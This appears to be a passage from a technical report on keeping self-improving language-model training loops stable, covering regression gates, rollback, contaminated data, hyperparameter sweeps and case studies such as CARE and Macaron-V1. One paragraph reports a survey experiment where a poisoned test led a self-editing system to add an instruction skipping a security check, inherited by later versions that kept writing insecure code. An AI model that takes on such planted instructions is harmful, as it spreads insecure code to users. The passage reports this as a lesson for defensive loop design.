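Each accepted candidate then becomes the model that the next one has to match. After ten such acceptances, the skill is ten points lower, even though no single comparison showed a loss of more than two points. The gate barely slows this decline, because an operator who replaces each discarded candidate with another of the same kind needs only about 12 or 13 attempts to get ten acceptances.

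The operator's records would also understate the damage. The gate rejects candidates with high measured losses, so the ones it accepts tend to be those whose losses were measured too low by chance. Their measured losses average about 0.6 points, and the logged losses would add up to about six points when the real total is ten.

### Fixed baselines, fresh questions and stricter thresholds

Comparing every candidate with the original model stops the drift much sooner. If the standard error stays at 1.2 points, the first candidate has an 80% chance of passing. The second, which would bring the total loss to two points, has a 50% chance, the third 20%, and the fourth about 5%. An operator who keeps submitting candidates will eventually get a fourth one through, but a ten-point loss becomes extremely unlikely.

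The comparison with the original becomes noisier as more answers change. If 20% of answers differ from the original's, 512 questions give a standard error of about two points, and the fourth candidate's chance of passing rises to 16%. A long loop therefore needs more questions to compare a candidate with the original than to check a single update.

A fixed baseline, like a frozen anchor, does not protect skills the model learned later. When the operator accepts a cycle that teaches a new skill, they can add questions on that skill to the protected set and use the updated model's score on them as the baseline.

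Fresh questions avoid the selection effect that makes a reused test less reliable. If an operator trains eight candidates that are no better or worse than the current model and keeps the one with the best score, luck alone makes it look about 1.7 points better, assuming the same standard error. New questions would show no gain on average. The selection effect occurs even when the reused questions stay out of the training data. Ariq and Shahid warn that each decision to accept or reject an update reveals something about the anchors.

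In its early sessions, the self-editing model chose an edit that gained 7.3 points on the practice problems it had used to find and test the edit, but 1.1 points on new problems. The new test also allowed much longer answers, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Pioneer Agent's 72.6% on the ARC-Challenge science questions may also be slightly inflated, because it was the highest of 11 scores on the same validation set.

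However, fresh questions would not have prevented the loop's ten-point loss, because an update with a true loss of one point passes a two-point tolerance 80% of the time, whether the questions are old or new. Preventing such losses requires a stricter threshold, a larger test or both. One stricter rule adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured loss and accepts the update only if the total is within the tolerance. An update with a true loss equal to the tolerance then passes only 5% of the time.

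| Rule | Questions | Harmless update passes | Update with a true one-point loss passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss of at most 2 points | 512 | 95% | 80% |
| Measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors of at most 2 points | 512 | 51% | 21% |
| Measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors of at most 2 points | 2,048 | 95% | 51% |
| Measured loss of at most 0.5 points | 7,800 | 95% | 5% |

With 512 questions, the stricter rule discards about half of the harmless updates, as does Pioneer Agent's policy of discarding every update whose score falls. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how long a candidate takes to train. GLiNER2 trains in two to five minutes, so discarding a good candidate wastes little time. Sage-Evolve-Preview's rounds took 12 hours on 64 processors, and running thousands more test questions would probably take less compute than repeating a round.

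It makes sense to set up the fixed baseline first, since it needs only saved answers and directly limits the total loss. The operator can then enlarge the test until harmless updates usually pass a strict rule, and set aside some unused questions to check the whole loop occasionally. Running the original model, the current model and a few saved checkpoints on those questions would show whether the gate's scores have become too optimistic.

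### What rollback cannot repair

Rollback restores the saved weights exactly, but someone has to notice the fault first. If an update damages a skill that no test question covers, the gate accepts it and later cycles build on it. By the time a user reports the problem, the saved weights from the previous cycle have the same fault.

If every accepted checkpoint is available, the operator can still find which update caused a newly discovered fault. They can write a test for the fault and run it on the checkpoint halfway through the sequence, then on the one halfway through whichever half contains the change, and so on. Twenty checkpoints need about five tests, provided the fault stays once it appears. If it began in cycle four, returning to cycle three removes it, along with everything else the model learned in the 17 cycles since. If the operator instead subtracts only the cycle-four update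 from the current weights, the later updates may not work properly, because they were trained on top of it.

Rolling back an update cannot fix a fault that is present in every checkpoint. A weakness in the original model carries through to every later version, so comparing them with the original will never reveal it. The comparison also cannot reveal a wrong reference answer in the test. In CLINC150, for example, the request "tell me about today weather" is labelled as being about the delivery of a replacement card. A gate that uses this label penalises a model for classifying the request correctly.

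A rollback restores a model's earlier weights but leaves contaminated data in the training files. If a damaged model wrote training examples before the operator removed it, the next candidate will learn from them. Atreja and colleagues simulated something similar with Qwen3-8B, using logs of mathematics problems in which a growing share of the entries were corrupted. In some corrupted entries, the problem says that someone "didn't buy" an item, but the stored answer assumes that they did. About 30% of the noisy failures went uncorrected, so the model trained on its own wrong answers.

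A model trained on all the logs fell from 71.6% to 62.6% after the first corrupted batch and was at 64.7% after two more batches. Pioneer Agent, which filtered the logs and could roll back, reached 81.2%. The two differed in several ways, so the gap does not measure the value of rollback alone. In a separate test, Atreja and colleagues gave every example a correct answer, including the corrupted ones. A model trained on all of these examples scored 64.4%, compared with 71.2% for one trained only on clean problems. Correcting the answers was apparently not enough, and the operator may have to delete the bad examples.

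Each generated example needs a label recording which checkpoint wrote it and in which cycle, so that an operator who rolls back to cycle three can remove or recheck everything that later models produced. Test questions that have leaked into the training data also need to be dealt with. The earlier weights may not contain the memorised answers, but the model will learn them again in the next cycle unless the operator removes the questions from the data or replaces them in the test.

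## Finding the settings at which the loop stays stable

A gate can stop a bad update, but the loop wastes compute if most candidate updates fail the gate. Finding settings that usually produce acceptable updates takes less compute. Published results offer a starting point for the search, but they don't give a range that is safe for every model. Cho and colleagues found that, on the same model, a learning rate that worked in one training recipe failed in another. The operator therefore has to find the range of settings that keeps their own loop stable.

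### A procedure for mapping the envelope

1. Fix the limits before training. Decide how much total regression from the original model is acceptable over the planned number of cycles, and the smallest target gain that would justify a cycle.
2. Sweep the learning rate and the number of steps on a single cycle. Rates spaced by a factor of three or four are close enough for a first pass. Saving weights partway through a run gives results for several step counts, but only if the rate stays constant after warm-up. A 200-step run whose rate decays to zero still has a high rate at step 100, so its midpoint differs from the end of a 100-step run.
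3. Discard settings that do too much damage or teach nothing. If a setting seems to teach nothing, first check that the saved weights changed and that more steps don't help.
4. Run the survivors for several cycles with at least three seeds each. Each run should generate its own data and use the real gate, because both affect what happens in later cycles.
5. Choose a setting away from the failure edge. A slightly higher rate or a few more steps should still keep the loop within the limits.
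6. Map again when the model, task or data changes. After a small change, it may be enough to rerun the chosen setting and the next riskier one, then repeat the full sweep if either result has moved by more than the noise.

### A hypothetical loop over ten cycles

Suppose a company wants to improve a model's answers to tax questions. The numbers here are invented. The model initially scores 50% on these questions, and this kind of training can't raise its score above 80%. The company plans ten cycles, allows a total loss of 3 points on general tests, and wants the tax score to rise by at least 1 point per cycle. Generating data and testing take 6 GPU-hours per cycle, and every 100 training steps take another 4. The tests are large enough that noise doesn't matter.

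The one-cycle sweep gives these results, with the target gain first and the change on the general tests second:

| Learning rate | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5e-7 | +0.4 / 0.0 | +0.8 / 0.0 |
| 1e-6 | +1.5 / −0.1 | +3.0 / −0.2 |
| 4e-6 | +6.0 / −0.4 | +9.0 / −1.5 |
| 1.6e-5 | −4.0 / −9.0 | −12.0 / −25.0 |

The model learns too little at the lowest rate and is ruined at the highest. In this first screen, the operator also discards any setting at which the model loses more than 0.5 points. Spread evenly over ten cycles, the 3-point limit would allow a loss of only 0.3 points per cycle, but a model that learns faster may need fewer cycles.

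Three settings remain. At a learning rate of 1e-6, 100 steps gain 1.5 points in 10 GPU-hours and 200 steps gain 3.0 points in 14, so the operator drops the shorter run. That leaves a cautious setting (1e-6 for 200 steps) and a fast one (4e-6 for 100 steps). Both gain 15 points for each point of regression, but the fast setting gains twice as much per cycle with less compute, so on this evidence it looks better.

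The operator then runs both for ten cycles. Each accepted cautious update closes 10% of the remaining gap to 80%, and each accepted fast update closes 20%. After k accepted updates,

cautious gain = 30 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

fast gain = 30 × (1 − 0.8ᵏ)

Each cautious update lowers the model's score on the general tests by 0.2 points. Fast updates do more damage as the model drifts, and four in a row would lower the score by 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 points. The gate discards any candidate that scores more than 3 points below the original model. After three fast updates the model is 2.4 points below, and a fourth would put it 4.0 below, so the gate discards it. The remaining attempts all start from the same weights and fail for the same reason.

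Now change one assumption, so that every fast update costs 0.4 points, as the first one did. The gate then accepts seven of them.

| | Cautious | Fast, growing losses | Fast, constant losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates accepted | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Updates rejected | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Target gain (points) | 19.5 | 14.6 | 23.7 |
| General regression (points) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Compute (GPU-hours) | 140 | 100 | 100 |

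If the losses grow, the cautious setting finishes about 5 points ahead with less regression, but uses 40% more compute. A company that needed only 14 points would still do better with the fast setting, which passes 14 points in three cycles and 30 GPU-hours, while the cautious setting takes six cycles and 84 GPU-hours. The fast setting's seven rejected updates waste 70 GPU-hours, most of which the operator could avoid by changing the settings after the first rejection.

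If the losses stay constant, the fast setting finishes 4.2 points ahead and uses 40 fewer GPU-hours, and its extra regression is within the limit. Replay might keep the losses constant. With replay batches a quarter the size of the new-task batches, it would add about one GPU-hour per cycle, plus the time to generate the replay text. The operator should also test a slightly higher rate and a slightly longer run before choosing the fast setting, since doubling its steps nearly quadruples the damage.

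### Why the first cycle can mislead

The two versions of the fast loop have identical first cycles, so a one-cycle test could not distinguish them. After three cycles their general scores differ by 1.2 points, which is about one standard error on the 512-question test in the earlier medical example. A trial over several cycles therefore needs a larger test, more seeds or both.

Later cycles also start from a different model, which may have a sharper loss or less room for new information. The data changes too, because the problems an improved model still gets wrong are likely to be harder.

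Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, survey such effects and argue that evidence of lasting improvement has to come from successive versions. They describe an experiment on a system that could edit its own agent's instructions. A poisoned test led it to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code, even after further rounds on a clean test. The experiment changed instructions rather than weights, but it shows that the effects of one bad cycle can continue after the cause is removed.

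Short sweeps can also miss rare failures. Suppose that at some setting, the loop has a 5% chance of collapsing in each cycle. A one-cycle sweep with two seeds would show no collapse about 90% of the time, but about 40% of ten-cycle runs would collapse. Even three ten-cycle runs without a collapse are weak evidence of stability. If 63% of such runs collapsed, three without a collapse would still occur about 5% of the time. This is one reason to choose settings well away from those where the loop starts to fail, and to keep saved weights even after a successful trial.

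### Settings that have to be tuned together

The learning rate and the number of steps are the most closely linked settings, because a lower rate often just needs more steps. A sweep that varies the rate but keeps the number of steps fixed may mostly measure how far each run got in training.

Batch size, the number of examples in each step, changes the number of steps when the amount of data is fixed. One pass over 1,024 examples takes 64 steps with batches of 16 but only 16 steps with batches of 64. Larger batches give less noisy gradients, but at the same learning rate the model's weights usually change less overall. An operator who enlarges the batch to use the hardware better may therefore need a higher learning rate or more passes.

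LoRA's rank can also change the effective step size. Many implementations multiply the update BA by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant the operator chooses. If α stays at 32, raising the rank from 16 to 64 cuts the multiplier from 2 to 0.5, so a test of rank also becomes a test of update size. The two main models in Mind Lab's *Macaron-V1* (2026) use ranks of 16 and 64 with α at 32 and 128, which keeps the multiplier at 2. Rank still affects how much the model can learn from an update and how much damage the update can do, so a learning rate tuned at one rank may not work at another even if the multiplier is the same.

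Replay can make a higher rate safe, so the rate sweep should include whatever replay the real loop will use. Adding replay while keeping every new example also lengthens each cycle. At the 23% replay share in the earlier medical experiment, a cycle with 256 new examples needs about 333 examples in total, which takes 21 steps instead of 16 at a batch size of 16.

Model size can change the best method as well as the best settings, as it did in Lin's GRPO runs. A small model is useful for finding bugs in the loop, but the operator should test for the range of stable settings on the model they will update.

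Testing four values each of the rate, steps, batch size, rank and replay share would take 1,024 settings, even with one seed and one model. A more practical approach is to test combinations of rate and steps while holding batch size, rank and replay share fixed, and then vary those three one at a time. Each change requires a small new sweep of the rate, because the old rate may no longer be suitable.

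### Five updates to a customer-service model

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in commercial use at Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service. The loop was meant to replace GPT-5.4 in customer service with a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both models served customers at the same time in seven regions, and the Gemma model trained on data from its own failures.

An outside frontier model, rather than the Gemma model itself, diagnoses those failures. It inspects the conversations and decides whether the fault lay with the Gemma model or with something else, such as a broken tool or an ambiguous policy. Staff repair the other faults. For the Gemma model's own errors, an outside model writes a correction to the first wrong decision, which an independent check must approve. The Gemma model is then trained by self-distillation, with the diagnosis and correction in the teacher's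 prompt. The teacher is a frozen copy of the previous version, so this anchor changes as the loop produces new versions.

The finished candidate handles simulated customer cases, and the outside model inspects the conversations for faults. The gate uses

combined score = ½ × (percentage of cases passed + 100 − percentage with a confirmed fault)

A candidate must at least match the current version's score, do well enough in an online comparison with GPT-5.4, and receive a person's approval. The previous version stays available as a fallback. Jiang and colleagues tested all six versions on the same 559 cases:

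| Version | Cases passed | Confirmed faults | Combined score | Customer satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the loop) | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| 1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| 2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| 3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| 4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| 5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

The first update would have been a poor predictor of the later ones. It cut the fault rate by 2.1 points, the next three together cut it by 0.2, and the fifth cut it by 2.1. The first update also raised the combined score while the satisfaction gap widened by 3.5 points. Customers left few ratings in the early periods, so the wider gap could be due to chance, but the second update started from that version anyway.

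Jiang and colleagues conclude that the final model reached parity with GPT-5.4 in customer satisfaction. The reported p-value of 0.47 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the true difference could be from 3 points worse to 6 points better. Engineers also changed the surrounding software between versions, which may explain part of the trend. Comparing the two models over the same period avoids much of this problem because each software change affected both.

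The fifth update included a small comparison of training methods. All six candidates started from version 4 and used the same 280 corrections:

- Supervised fine-tuning on the corrections broke the model, which began calling tools continuously.
- Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the correction over its original error, made it hand conversations to human staff in the first turn. It passed only 15.1% of the cases but had a fault rate of 1.88%, because it made so few decisions.
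- Four versions of self-distillation, with different forms of the KL loss, had combined scores of 94.56, 95.07, 95.80 and 96.07.

Version 4 had scored 95.53, so only two of the six candidates met the gate's score requirement. Judged by fault rate alone, the preference-trained model would have looked like one of the best, so an envelope needs a minimum gain as well as a regression limit. Jiang and colleagues don't report tuning the learning rate separately for supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show that this method always fails on a few hundred examples.

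The choice of limit also determined whether any candidate would succeed. The winner passed about six fewer cases than version 4 but had 12 fewer faulty conversations, so its combined score rose. A separate one-point limit on the loss in cases passed would have rejected it and every other candidate that took the full test. A six-case difference may be noise, but the averaging rule would also allow a real loss of that size. The winning score is probably slightly too high as well, because the researchers used the same 559 cases to choose the winner and to report its result.

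The winning run updated all the weights, with a peak learning rate of 5e-6 and 210 steps of four examples each. Jiang and colleagues report no learning-rate sweep, so it is unknown how far these settings are from ones that would make the loop fail. They also didn't measure general abilities outside customer service, or whether the final model still follows older company policies when given them as instructions.

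### Separate schedules in Macaron-V1

Macaron-V1, which Mind Lab released in August 2026, limits what each update can change by dividing the system into parts. The larger version freezes its base model, the 744-billion-weight GLM-5.2, and adds four LoRA adapters for chat, agent tasks, coding and user interfaces. The chat adapter routes each user message to one of the four.

Each part has its own release schedule. The base changes when a new general-purpose model is available, and an adapter changes when there is enough good evidence to train on. The harness around the model can change more often because it needs no training. A new ability can therefore start as a tool or instruction and move into an adapter later. Harness changes must pass an automatic test on the affected tasks, and a person reviews any changes that involve tool access or safety boundaries.

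Mind Lab tested how much harness changes could achieve without any weight update. It collected 122 simulated computer-terminal tasks that the frozen base model had failed, then searched for instructions, tools and checks that would help it pass. Over 450 attempts, the model passed every task at least once. However, the search kept retrying unsolved tasks, and the better of the two configurations tried on the whole set passed only 11. The result suggests that an operator should try changing the harness before training on a failure, but it doesn't show that one harness could fix all the failures.

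Separate adapters also make some damage easier to contain. Retraining the coding adapter leaves the chat adapter's weights unchanged, and the operator can restore the old coding adapter without a new copy of the base model. Users can still see a regression if messages go to the wrong adapter or a harness change affects several skills. If the base model changed, the operator would have to test every adapter again and probably remap its training settings.

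Mind Lab compared the smaller version of Macaron-V1, whose adapters were trained only on text, with its base model on five image-understanding scores. Four scores rose, while one perception score fell by about 3%, from 1,786 to 1,733. Mind Lab did not repeat the runs, so it is unclear how much of these changes was noise. The evaluation also covered only one release, not successive generations of adapters, so it is unknown whether separate schedules keep regression low over many updates.
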